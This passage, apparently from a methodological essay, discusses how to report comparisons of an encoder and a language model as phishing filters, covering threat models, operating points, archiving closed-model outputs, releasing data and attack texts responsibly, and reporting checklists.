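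The table also shows that the encoder catches slightly more phishing than the language model when there is no attack, and that the two perform almost equally after an attacker's first ten queries. A provider that can block attackers that early has little reason to pay 50 times as much per email for the language model.

### The same headline with two entries missing

If the company publishes the same headline without the threat model and the operating point, the percentages are still correct, but readers can no longer tell what they mean.

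If a report omits the threat model, readers can't tell whether the attacker saw the encoder's probabilities but only the language model's labels, or whether the tester wrote all the emails to fool the encoder and then reused them on the language model. Either would put the encoder at a disadvantage.

If a report omits the operating point, readers can't tell whether both classifiers flag legitimate emails at the same rate. The language model might flag 5% of them and the encoder 1%, which at 49,000 legitimate emails a day would be 2,450 false alarms compared with 490. If the company lowered the encoder's threshold until it also flagged 5%, the encoder might catch more than 62% of the attacked emails. The headline could therefore lead the company to choose the worse filter.

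### Releasing results from closed models

A vendor can change or withdraw a closed model, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test. They can still check the results if the original researchers save the model's responses. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) describes such an archive for three hosted decision models. It contains the exact requests and responses, all attempts, and the model identifiers the service returned, with access credentials removed. It also separates planned repeats from retries, so readers don't mistake a failed connection for a change in the model's answer.

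The researchers use hashes to match each response to the exact request that produced it. A hash can reveal that someone has altered a saved file but can't show that the vendor left the model unchanged.

Saved outputs also allow new analyses. Iqbal and colleagues released the probabilities for every test item and simulated changes in class shares by resampling their saved results. Testing a new prompt or an adaptive attack would still require access to the model.

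The encoder is easier to share because the company can publish its weights and code, unless the weights might reveal private emails. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the exact model from the experiment. They mention one group that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them.

### Private emails and harmful attack texts

A company usually can't publish its employees' emails, but it may be able to publish one row per email with a random identifier, the correct label and both models' answers. Readers can then repeat the paired test. Random identifiers are safer than plain hashes because anyone with a copy of an email could compute its hash and confirm that the email was in the test set.

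If texts are public but can't be redistributed, a rebuild script can download them from the original source and check them against hashes, although any texts that have since been deleted will be missing. For private data, Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic imitation. Outsiders can run the code on it but can't verify the original score.

Promising to share data on request is much less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had made this promise. For 1,669 of them (93%), the data were never shared.

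Publishing attack texts requires more caution, since criminals could use a phishing email that gets past a working filter. But if the researcher withholds every text, readers can't check whether the edited emails are still phishing. Many of the apparent successes in the benchmark by Lan and colleagues failed a similar check.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the result for each email, the reviewers' judgements and a small sample of texts with working links removed. An independent institution could hold the full set and give access to researchers who need it for defensive work. The report should name the institution and the conditions for access, because promises to share data on request are not always kept. If the attacks work on a filter in current use, the researcher should tell the vendor before publishing anything that would help others reproduce them.

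### Full reporting or a minimum set

Even an optional checklist may improve reporting. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The following year, the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including these materials, and over 75% of submissions did. Other changes in the field may have contributed to the rise.

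Checking that the materials work takes much more effort. Kapoor and colleagues describe two researchers who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers for a journal's special issue and succeeded with seven. A completed checklist doesn't guarantee a good experiment. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole list, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item on it.

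Shared formats could reduce the work of reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that leaderboards, papers and company blogs use incompatible formats and omit information needed to interpret the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a standard record of who ran a test, which model and settings they used, how they calculated the scores and, where available, the result for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely publish the results for each item. Its developers are building software to convert existing files.

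Most entries in the reporting table take only minutes to complete, because they record decisions the researcher has already made. Running adaptive attacks, repeating the training and having people check the edited emails take much more time and resources. Requiring all three could prevent small research groups from publishing useful comparisons.

Tang and Zheng propose a shorter reporting card. It covers the model version and date, the difficulty of the test, two baselines, intervals from repeated runs, and calibration on separate data. For systems that pass uncertain cases to another model, it adds a threshold fixed in advance and tested in a new setting. The card leaves out label use, which is a serious omission when one side of the comparison is a trained classifier.

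At a minimum, a report should include the information that readers can't reconstruct. Readers who have the output for each item can calculate confidence intervals, apply another rule for invalid answers and, if the model returned probabilities, change the threshold, but they can't work out how many labels each method used or how many prompts the researcher tried. Every report should therefore state the question, model versions and dates, label use, instructions, readout and operating point, and release the item-level outputs where possible.

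A report that claims robustness must also state the threat model, the attack budget and what counts as a successful attack, and one that claims value for money must state the costs. If the researcher didn't run an attack, the report can state "no attack tested" so that nobody mistakes high accuracy on clean inputs for evidence of robustness.
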